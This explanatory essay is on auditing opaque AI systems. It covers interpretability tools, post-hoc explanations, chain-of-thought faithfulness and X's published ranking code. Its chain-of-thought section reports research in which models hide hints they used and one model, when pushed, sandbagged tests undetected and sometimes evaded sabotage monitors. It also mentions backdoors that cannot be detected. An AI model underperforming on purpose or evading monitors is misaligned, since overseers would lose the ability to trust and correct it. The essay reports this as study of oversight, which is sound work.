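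OpenAI's researchers tried to make the circuits themselves simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they forced most of a model's weights to zero during training, then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a given simple task. On average across the tasks they chose, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were roughly as good at predicting text. When the researchers removed a circuit and left the rest of the model intact, the model did badly at the task, so it did depend on the circuit. But these results do not show how much of the model's other behaviour anyone could explain.

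The individual weights in these models come closer to having a meaning of their own, as they do in the lender's one-line formula. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can each be explained individually. The same method did not achieve this on ordinary models. As a partial solution for models that already exist, OpenAI's researchers train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert the internal activity of one into that of the other. The sparse model is then a kind of surrogate that has to match the original's intermediate steps as well as its outputs.

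*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, a tool developed at Anthropic to describe a model's internal activity in words. The lens measures how a pattern of activity affects, on average across many contexts, the words the model goes on to produce. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never writes them (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). When "France" is active in this way, for example, the model can use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent.

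The researchers also stopped Claude, Anthropic's language model, from using this part of its activity. It still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities, according to the online post *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*. Most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts, does not involve these concepts, according to the same post. The lens therefore covers a small but important share of the activity. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, an auditor might find that the concept "foreigner" was active before a refusal. Not finding such a concept would be weaker evidence, because a habit learned in training could affect the answer without involving these concepts.

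*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a language model's internal activity at a given point into text, then tries to restore the activity from the text alone. If the restored activity is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. This is a useful check, but it does not guarantee that a human reader will get the same information from the text as the system does.

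The amount of text an auditor must inspect is also becoming a problem. Goworek and colleagues point out that the Jacobian lens generates more text about a model's workings than the model writes. They suggest giving the repetitive inspection to other AI systems, but the auditor would then depend on models that are also unreadable.

### Limits that better tools cannot remove

Many of these shortcomings may disappear as the tools improve, but others are mathematical. Suppose a form has 20 boxes and the rule, known as parity, is to refuse everyone who ticks an odd number of them. Ticking one more box always reverses the decision, so a decision tree has to check every box before it reaches a decision. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations of ticks.

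A neural network needs only one unit per box. For three boxes, where x, y and z are 1 if ticked and 0 if not, it looks like this:

```
a = max(0, x + y + z)
b = max(0, x + y + z - 1)
c = max(0, x + y + z - 2)
odd = a - 2*b + 2*c
```

With three ticks, the units are 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With two ticks, they are 2, 1 and 0, and the output is 2 − 2 + 0 = 0.

| Boxes | Leaves in the tree | Units in the network |
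|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |

A smaller tree doesn't even approximate the rule. If a tree for the 20-box form checks only 19 boxes before it decides, one box is still unknown, and half the possible forms that reach each leaf are odd. If all combinations are equally common, its fidelity is 50%, the same as a coin toss.

Parity is easy to put into words, though, and MIPS recovered a correct program for a running version of it. The obstacle is the tree, which a translator can avoid by choosing another form of description. But no form of description is short for every rule. The 20 boxes allow 1,048,576 combinations, and a rule can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. Each rule needs its own exact description, and there are far fewer short texts than rules. Most rules therefore need a description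 of around a million bits, or 131,000 characters of plain text. With 40 boxes, the figure is about 137 billion characters. A short description of such a rule has to be wrong about some of the cases.

Real models show the same trade-off between short and exact descriptions. Cutting the circuit graphs to a tenth of their size lost about a fifth of the behaviour they explained. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a language model, at any given size, that best reproduces the full model's output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the model's most likely next words. That part may be enough for an auditor who wants to know what a model usually does, but an auditor looking for a rare and harmful output needs the rest as well.

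Even where a short description exists, it may take too long to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) ranks kinds of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. One is the refused applicant's question of how few facts would have to change to reverse the decision. A computer can always answer this quickly for a decision tree or a formula with one weight per fact. For neural networks, the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

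Another way to explain a decision is to find the smallest set of facts that guarantees it, whatever the other facts are. Finding this set is easy for the one-weight formula. For networks, it is harder than answering the refused applicant's question. It is NP-complete even for decision trees, so a person who can follow a tree from top to bottom may still have no quick way to find the smallest set.

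Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, reached similar conclusions about circuits. Finding a circuit that accounts for a behaviour is intractable in many versions of the problem, and many of these stay intractable even if an approximate answer is enough. Some more modest questions about circuits can be solved quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites their work, pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

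The usual reply is that all these results concern the worst case. No fast method works on some networks, but those networks may look nothing like the ones people train. Good evidence supports this reply. Finding the best rule list is also hard in general, yet CORELS did it in under a minute on the Broward County records. Huang and colleagues went from 16 million lines to three. Training also favours some rules over others, so most learned rules may have short descriptions even though most possible rules don't.

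But the reply has to be checked for each model, and it looks unlikely to hold for some ordinary tasks. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules. Its networks were right about 50% of the time, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same shape. This is weak evidence, because Astra had no access to the images and only one attempt at each network, but it suggests that the trained network relies on much that is hard to state as a design.

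An auditor whose search fails also can't easily tell why. Huang and colleagues think the models they couldn't translate contain no short program, but they acknowledge that their method can miss one. An owner who wants to conceal something may also make the model hard to translate on purpose. Cryptographers have shown that for some kinds of model, whoever trains the model can plant a hidden behaviour that no practical inspection would detect, even with full access to the weights.

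## Can an explanation from the system or its owner be trusted as evidence?

A lender that refuses an applicant is more likely to send an explanation of that one decision, which standard software can generate, than a translation of the whole model, which applicants rarely get. If a language model was involved, it may also have written out its reasoning before it answered. Both texts are much easier to read than weights, but the explanation comes from the party under review and the reasoning comes from the system itself.

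### How the explanations are made

Feature attribution gives each fact about the applicant a number for its contribution to the decision. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work on any model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them, and fits a formula with one weight per fact to the results. This formula, called a surrogate, approximates the model for very similar applicants. Its weights are the explanation, and they show roughly how much the score moves when one fact changes a little.

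SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. It starts from the group's average score, switches the facts one at a time from the group's values to the applicant's, and records how the score changes. The change from each fact can depend on the order of switching, so SHAP averages it over all orders to get that fact's contribution. If the score is a weighted sum of the facts, the order makes no difference, and each fact's contribution is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the group's average.

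The lender's one-line formula gave a score of −0.30 to an applicant with an income of 32, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, and the lender refused the applicant. Suppose the lender uses all approved applicants as its reference group, and they have an average income of 50, an average debt of 10 and no missed payments. It could equally use only approved applicants with low incomes, who have an average income of 30, an average debt of 4 and no missed payments.

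| Fact | LIME: change in score per unit | SHAP: all approved applicants | SHAP: approved applicants on low incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.05 | 0.05 × (32 − 50) = −0.90 | 0.05 × (32 − 30) = +0.10 |
| Debt | −0.10 | −0.10 × (12 − 10) = −0.20 | −0.10 × (12 − 4) = −0.80 |
| Missed payments | −0.70 | −0.70 × (1 − 0) = −0.70 | −0.70 × (1 − 0) = −0.70 |

Under LIME, a thousand euros of debt matters twice as much as a thousand euros of income. Under SHAP with the first reference group, income is the main cause of the refusal, contributing more than four times as much as debt. With the second group, debt is the main cause and income counts slightly in the applicant's favour. All three columns are correct, because each describes something different about the same formula. But an applicant who reads "main reason: low income" can't tell which method or reference group produced it.

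A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision, such as 3,000 euros less debt or 6,000 euros more income. The applicant can act on such an explanation, and computing it requires only black-box access to the model. Here too the lender can choose which change to mention, because several would have been enough.

### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the freedom to choose among explanations makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposed interests. Developers debugging their own model can run several methods and learn from the differences. But a lender that expects a complaint has an incentive to pick the explanation that is hardest to contest. It can do this without lying, by choosing the method, the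 method's settings, the reference group and the exact shape of the model, and defending each choice as reasonable.

In their experiments, explanations diverged widely even on small public datasets. They applied four attribution methods to the same model and the same person, described by 12 facts. One version of SHAP gave great weight to the first fact, while another method ranked the ninth highest. On German credit records with 20 facts per person, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for a second model that had reached the same decision. On a set of breast cancer records, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. A reader of such an explanation may be unable to tell whether the model learned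 anything.

Bordt and colleagues go further and claim that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for a decision. In the lender's three-unit network, for example, the same applicant scores −0.2 with one missed payment, −0.8 with two and −1.4 with none. Adding or removing a missed payment makes the score worse, so it is neither right nor wrong to say that the missed payment "counted against" the applicant. A single number for the missed payment's contribution cannot show that both changes worsen the score.

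A regulator could reduce the lender's discretion by prescribing a method and a reference group. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) takes a step toward this by ranking methods on how well properties such as robustness fit the European rules. But *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found no attribution method that was best under all the conditions it tested, so any method the regulator chose would be poor in some of them. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), tiny changes to the input can also alter a LIME explanation even though the prediction stays the same. And the lender would still choose among equally accurate models. Bordt and colleagues trained two such models on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.

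*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) considers a dishonest owner who answers from a remote server. It compares the owner to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but blames the dress code. The owner decides with the rule it wants to hide, then constructs a harmless rule that gives the same result for this person and presents that rule as the explanation. The explanation fits the person's facts and the decision, which are all the person can check. The paper proves that a single explanation therefore cannot rule out discrimination. False explanations will contradict one another somewhere, but only someone who sends many queries can find the contradictions, and the chance of finding one is low in practical settings.

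### What changes when the auditor has the model

An auditor who can run the lender's model can test whether the lender's explanation hides the use of nationality by submitting the same applicant twice with only the nationality changed. This works only if the lender has handed over the model it actually uses. The test also misses discrimination through a related fact such as postcode. To detect that, the auditor needs to compare the model's decisions across groups.

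Bordt and colleagues think black-box access already makes the lender's explanations redundant. An examiner has to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and might as well use that access to test for discrimination and ignore the explanation. An examiner who also has the source code and training data can rule out tampering with the explanation software, but still cannot establish which explanation is correct. Nor can the examiner object to a well-performing network design merely because a different design would have produced different explanations.

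Full access therefore lets an auditor detect a false explanation, but it doesn't settle which of several true ones to prefer. The auditor can often avoid the second problem by asking a narrower question, such as "Would the lender have approved this applicant without the missed payment?" Under the one-line formula, the only answer is yes, because −0.30 + 0.70 = 0.40. The answer to "Was the missed payment the main reason?" depends on which column of the table the auditor uses. But lending rules sometimes require an answer to this second question. India's central bank, for example, requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reason or reasons in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

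### From a strange explanation to a wrong decision

An applicant who wants to do better next time needs different information from one who thinks the lender made a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have concentrated on the first applicant and that the usual methods give the second very little to work with. The hope was that an explanation would reveal an error by conflicting with common sense. They prove that, even when common sense is right, such a conflict shows only that the model is wrong about some case close to the applicant's, which may not be the applicant's own.

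A counterfactual explanation could reveal, for example, that the three-unit network refuses an applicant with a clean record but would have approved the same applicant with one missed payment. The model is clearly wrong in at least one of these cases, but the mistake may be the approval, and perhaps the lender should refuse both applicants. Since most models make some errors, the lender can concede this one and still refuse the applicant with the clean record.

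Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a decision by its own standards:

- Disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models with the same procedure, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. Either the 70 or the 30 misjudge what the facts warrant, so a model picked from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this person.
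- Incorrect data. If the lender recorded a debt of 12 when it was really 8, the one-line formula gives 1.60 − 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 and the applicant should have the loan.
- Facts the model never received. A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce dated drafts of the essay.

The 30% figure rests on the assumption that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. It is a reason to review the refusal, but not proof that the refusal was wrong. The second kind of evidence is more decisive, but explanations are bad at exposing it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls counterfactuals an inefficient tool for finding errors in data or computation. "You would have got the loan with 3,000 euros less debt" sounds like advice to pay something off, whereas a list of the facts on file would immediately reveal a mistake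 in the recorded debt. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want applicants to see that list and try out corrected figures on the model.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, objects to technical explanations for a different reason. He thinks most people can do nothing with weights and formulas, and that a lender who supplies them creates a "regulatory fiction", complying formally with the law without helping the customer understand the decision. He cites experiments in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of LIME and similar tools. He argues that nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired, so a lender should likewise justify its decision with the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that connects them.

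A justification of this kind gives the applicant something to dispute. But it is weaker evidence of what the model did than a technical explanation, because Górski deliberately separates the reasons for a decision from the process that led to it. Le Merrer and Trédan's bouncer could write an excellent justification while hiding his real reason for turning someone away. Lawyers and computer scientists have not yet settled such differences. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most research meant to connect law and explanation methods fails to do so.

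### A language model's account of itself

Many language models write a chain of thought, which is text that comes before the answer or action. A model learns to write this text in training, like any other text, so someone has to test whether it is faithful, meaning whether it names what actually produced the answer. The test is needed even though the text looks like a record of deliberation and the owner need not have written it for the applicant.

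*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two experiments from 2023 that raised early doubts about models' explanations. In one, models based their answers on superficial cues in the prompt and wrote plausible reasoning that rationalised them. In the other, models could still reach the correct answer after researchers cut their chains of thought short or inserted errors, so the written steps were evidently not necessary.

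Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they took this as evidence that it had used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%.

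If a model mentions only 25% of the hints it uses, its silence is nearly worthless as evidence that it didn't use one. Suppose it used a hint in 100 of 200 cases and never mentions a hint it didn't use. It would mention the hint in 25 cases and be silent in 175, but it would have used the hint in 75 of those 175, or 43%. A reviewer who began with a 50% suspicion that the model used the hint should therefore lower it only to 43% after finding no mention.

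Planted hints are artificial, and a model can follow one without having to work anything out in writing. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints, for instance by asking logically opposed yes-or-no questions and comparing the arguments. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found the same result using only one kind of hint.

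A chain of thought can be useful to someone monitoring a system without being perfectly faithful, as long as it reveals misbehaviour. Researchers call this property monitorability, and for a time the results were more encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measured whether a person could follow the text and whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems, although the test gave them no reason to hide anything. OpenAI ran 13 evaluations the same year, summarised in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026). In nearly all settings, a monitor that read the chain of thought detected far more than one that saw only the actions. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, and asking the model follow-up questions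 helped.

The next year, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's technical documentation, as quoted by The Stack, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

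OpenAI had no commercial reason to exaggerate this finding, so it deserves more weight than a developer's reassurance would. But the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade. Without such instructions, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's evaluations, and OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

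Future models may put less of their reasoning into readable words. OpenAI built Astra with looped transformers, which pass internal activity through parts of the network repeatedly and so can do more computation between written words. Safety researchers told Fortune (2026) they feared that competitors would copy and extend this design until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's results.

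### What a chain of thought can still prove

A chain of thought is much better evidence that a model considered something than that it did not. If a model that assesses loan applications writes "the applicant is foreign, so the risk is higher" before it refuses, the lender has something to explain. The sentence proves at least that the model had processed the applicant's nationality before it decided. It does not prove that the nationality changed the outcome, because it may be a rationalisation like those in the early experiments.

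An auditor who can run the model can test this by deleting the sentence, or replacing "foreign" with "local", and letting the model continue from there. If the refusals turn into approvals, the sentence mattered. If nothing changes, the refusals did not depend on that sentence, but the nationality may still have influenced the decision from elsewhere in the input. The auditor therefore has to change it there as well. Both tests require the recorded text and the same version of the model. The auditor also has to run them several times to separate the effect from chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

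How far a chain of thought can be trusted also depends on the length and difficulty of the task. A model can refuse a loan or follow a hint without writing anything down. Carrying out a long calculation or planning a break-in over many steps is harder without writing out the intermediate results, and OpenAI suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. A complete and coherent chain of thought is therefore fairly good evidence of how a model solved a hard problem, but poor evidence that a quick decision about a person was unbiased. To test for bias, an auditor has to change the person's details and compare the results.

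## What did X reveal when it published its ranking algorithm?

An owner can publish the system for anyone to inspect instead of explaining single decisions. X, formerly Twitter, has several times published the program that fills its "For You" feed, the page of posts users see when they open the app. X is the only major social network to have released parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

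### From hand-set values to a learned ranker

Twitter first released the code on 31 March 2023. Its owner, Elon Musk, said that any interested person could now determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A neural network predicted how likely the viewer was to react to a post in various ways. A formula then multiplied each prediction by a fixed value and added up the results. Twitter's staff had chosen these values, so readers could see and dispute them. According to figures reported at the time by the researcher Sol Messing, one reply was worth as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author reacted to it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* adds that negative feedback counted heavily. It warns that platforms change such values often, and Twitter had already updated the file once by then.

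The code also openly favoured paying users. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), researchers at the University of St. Gallen, examined its history in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. In March 2023, the program multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark, which users could buy through a subscription, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other viewers.

Twitter did not release the trained network, its training data or many other parameters. Some readers also misunderstood what it did release. There were reports that Twitter was pushing down posts about Ukraine, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that Messing checked the code in question and found that it belonged to Spaces, an audio service.

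Musk had said that the live algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that the public code would reflect substantial improvements. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to the public code, in July 2023 and September 2025, so Social Media Today was slightly unfair when it complained in January 2026 that X had never updated it.

On 10 January 2026, Musk promised that within seven days X would publish all the code that selects posts and advertisements, and that it would repeat this every four weeks with notes for developers. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X released the code on 20 January. The new code ranks posts with a transformer derived from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. In its description of the code, X (2026) claims to have eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

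### How the new system ranks a post

When a user opens the feed, one part of the program collects recent posts from the accounts they follow. Another part, called Phoenix, converts the user's past activity and all other posts into lists of numbers and picks the posts that match the user best. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

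Next, the transformer predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The program combines the predictions:

score = sum of (weighting × probability) over all the actions.

X's staff set the weightings, but the transformer's weights, which produce the probabilities, come from training. Unwelcome actions such as reporting have negative weightings. The program then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly and adjusts those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. According to the developer's guide *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it selects 50 posts but shows only 35, because a final check may remove some.

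Suppose a user could see a holiday photo by a friend or a sarcastic remark by a stranger. This example uses invented numbers and only three actions.

| Action | Weighting | Friend's photo | Stranger's remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Reply | 10 | 1% → 0.10 | 5% → 0.50 |
| Report | −200 | 0.01% → −0.02 | 0.05% → −0.10 |
| Sum | | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| After multiplying strangers' posts by 0.75 | | 0.28 | 0.34 |

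The remark comes first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo, because replies count ten times as much as likes. Anyone who knows the weightings can see this. But retraining the transformer could reverse the order without any change to the code or the weightings. If the retrained model predicts a 3% chance of a reply to the remark, the remark's score drops to (0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10) × 0.75 = 0.19, and the photo comes first.

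### What X left out

The January release contained neither the trained transformer nor its training data. X also withheld the weightings "for security reasons", although it had published them in 2023. Musk conceded that "the algorithm is dumb and needs massive improvements", but said that at least the public could watch X improve it.

The researchers whom Engadget interviewed criticised the release. John Thickstun of Cornell University called the code "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, could not reproduce the ranking without the model. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased regardless of its code. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also doubts that releasing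 part of the code can settle complaints that X favours Musk and his allies, because Grok's role in the ranking is unclear.

Lazzaroni overstated the change by saying that the 2023 system counted actual likes and replies, whereas the new one relies on Grok's predictions of what the user will do. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. The important difference is that X had since removed many of the hand-written rules around the predictions.

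Published code can still reveal things users would not have suspected. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, another developer's reading of the code, points out a step that guesses the viewer's gender and attaches a confidence score to the guess.

On 15 May 2026, X added a small, trained two-layer version of Phoenix and a program that uses it to find and rank posts. Outsiders could now run this version, but not the one that ranks posts on X. In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let third parties check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

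The 13 August release did not go that far, but it was much larger than the earlier ones and included the weightings. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. A 1% chance that the user will copy the link therefore adds as much to the score as a 40% chance of a like. Publishing the weightings also makes it harder to believe that X had to remove them in January for security reasons.

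X still withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules. Its reason, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, is that spammers could use them to get around the rules. This is plausible for a spam filter, but outsiders can't check whether it justifies each omission. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, adds that X left out the advertising auction and the weights of the live Phoenix model, and replaced several cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could run the ranker themselves, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. If the guide is right, they can't run it with the weights that X uses.

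| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code, weightings, boosts for paying users | Trained model, training data, many parameters |
| September 2025 | Rebuilt code that calls on Grok | Trained models, training data, live weightings, Grok's prompts |
| January 2026 | Rewritten code, structure of the transformer | Trained model, training data, weightings |
| May 2026 | Small trained model, more code | Live model, training data, weightings |
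| August 2026 | Weightings, filters, much more code | Live model, training data, Grok's prompts, some cut-offs |

### The label file and the promised updates

In August, X also began testing a file that lists the labels it has attached to a user's account and posts over the past month, including labels that can limit how many people see a post. X wants people to "answer for themselves whether a platform is limiting their reach". The test covers randomly selected accounts that are at least a year old and have posted at least ten times in the past month. X suggests users give the file and the published code to a language model and ask it what is affecting their reach.

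For a user who suspects that X is hiding their posts, this file is more useful than the code, which describes only what X could do to a post. But Fernandez (2026), in *X publishes more of its ranking code*, points out that the file may not show how much a label reduced a post's reach. He also thinks that an empty file would support the view that the user's posts got worse. That goes too far, because the transformer can also give a post a low score without leaving a label.

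X did not keep to its four-week schedule. Four updates were due between the January release and mid-May, and seven by the August release. A copy of the code that includes the May update records only three changes, including the original publication, so X had made at most two of the first four updates. The only notes in X's description, dated 15 May, are seven short items about new components, and they do not explain how the order of posts would change. In August, X said that it would continue to update the code but, as Fernandez notes, published no schedule.

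### What two auditors could establish from the code

Outsiders rarely get to audit a ranking system by reading its code. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits. Only one inspected source code directly, and it did not concern a recommendation system. For their own audit, they read the September 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, and compared parts of it with the 2023 versions. They did not analyse the January 2026 code, because X's help pages still referred to the older code and they had already begun their analysis. Their findings concern a system that X has since rewritten.

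They worked backwards from the code that assembles the finished feed, tracing each decision to the components and data behind it until they had explained it or reached something X had not released. They also checked that the feed could reach each piece of code, and sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
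| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The reduction for strangers' posts, 0.75 unless X overrides it |
| Interface only | That a decision takes place and what signals it produces | Grok's labels for each post |
| Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which get extra distribution |

One of their examples is a reply by an author with a blue checkmark, which the program considers for a viewer who doesn't follow that author. They could establish that the program drops the reply if it is more than 48 hours old, and that it multiplies the reply's score by 0.75 twice, leaving 0.5625 of it. But they could not work out the score itself, because it comes from a model that X runs elsewhere. The published code sets all 30 weightings to zero, which would make every post's weighted sum zero. X sets the real values when the program runs.

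They found 13 of these dead ends in total, where the running code depends on something outside the release. The missing pieces included both ranking models, the weightings and the instructions Grok uses to label posts. X has not published the criteria Grok uses for "slop" or "low quality". Even with Grok's weights and instructions, an auditor might get a different label for the same post, because a language model's output can vary.

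The check for reachable code prevented false alarms. The published code contained 36 references to parameters that no longer exist, all in leftovers from 2023 that the new feed never runs. These leftovers included filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who searched for that word could easily have accused X of suppressing its competitors' posts in 2025, much as people had misread the code for Spaces.

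Their most sensitive finding was that Grok can label a post's political leaning as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and they found no filter, model input or scoring step that used it. However, the program can record how many posts of each kind it showed to each viewer. This recording is switched off in the published code, and they could not tell whether X had turned it on or who used the records.

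The audit therefore showed which mechanisms existed in the release, but not which ones were active or how they affected users. Bekavac and Mayer ask X to publish the values it actually uses, document Grok's instructions and accuracy, mark code that no longer runs, and update the public version whenever the live one changes. The August release partly met the first request, but only for the rewritten system.

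### When a rule moves into the weights

The boosts for paying users show how a preference can become harder to find. The 2023 code contained multipliers of 4 and 2, so a critic could object to the 4 and a programmer could change it to 1. The 2025 code dropped the multipliers, but the ranking model still received data on whether the author had a blue checkmark. The model could therefore raise or lower paying authors' scores by an amount that does not appear anywhere in the code, which leaves critics and programmers no such number to discuss.

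A model can also learn a preference from an old rule. If the boost put subscribers' posts higher in people's feeds, those posts probably got more likes, and a model trained on those likes may have learned to expect more of them for subscribers. Deleting the boost would not remove what the model had learned. Nobody has shown that this happened at X. The code is equally consistent with the model having learned to ignore the checkmark.

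The same question remains open for the rewritten system. X lists verification status among the information the program fetches about each author, but its description doesn't establish whether the transformer uses it. The weightings published in August can't settle this, because the program applies them after the transformer has made its predictions. In the invented example, the stranger's remark came first because its predicted chance of a reply was 5% rather than 3%. An auditor with all the weightings could not tell whether a checkmark had raised that prediction.

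Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing the checkmark's effect directly by scoring matching posts with it switched on and off. This requires access to the live model. Anyone can run a similar test on the small model X released in May if it accepts the checkmark as an input, but the live model may score subscribers' posts differently.

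## What can a downloadable change log show, and what can it not?

Readers of X's code could see that the multipliers for paying users were gone, but not what the ranking model had learned. Other learned systems have the same problem, because the changes that people write by hand are the easiest to log.

### Six things to log

A developer can keep dated records of at least six things.

| Record | What a reader can learn | What stays unknown |
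|---|---|---|
| Code | Which lines changed | Whether the live system runs this code |
| Settings | The old and new values | How many people the change affects |
| Written instructions | The exact wording | How the model responds to it |
| Training data and method | Which examples or rewards the developer added | What the model learned from them |
| Weights | Whether the file changed, and by how much | What the system now does differently |
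| Test results | Performance on the chosen tests | Behaviour that nobody tested |

Suppose the lender changes `missed >= 2` to `missed >= 3` in its hand-written rule. A reader can tell from this one line that the lender now approves applicants with exactly two missed payments, as long as their debt is at most half their income, and treats everyone else as before.

Records of settings can be nearly as clear, if someone updates them promptly. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that one of its models spends reasoning at two settings, and unintentionally shortened it at a third. OpenAI reported this in *Model Release Notes*, its public log of changes to ChatGPT's models, in an entry dated 4 February, when it restored the old value. Software that automatically logged every new value would have recorded the mistake 25 days earlier.

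### A list of altered weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new examples. It usually changes many weights slightly. The lender's three-unit network has only twelve weights, but that is enough to show why a list of the changes explains little. Versions 2 and 3 below are alternative updates of version 1.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit *a*: income, debt, missed | 0.10, −0.20, −0.50 | 0.20, −0.40, −1.00 | 0.11, −0.19, −0.49 |
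| Unit *b*: income, debt, missed | −0.05, 0.10, 1.00 | −0.10, 0.20, 2.00 | −0.06, 0.09, 0.99 |
| Unit *c*: income, debt, missed | 0.05, 0.05, −2.00 | 0.10, 0.10, −4.00 | 0.04, 0.04, −2.01 |
| Score: *a*, *b*, *c* | 1.00, −0.50, −1.00 | 0.50, −0.25, −0.50 | 1.01, −0.49, −0.99 |
| Applicant with income 32, debt 12, one missed payment | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.68 |

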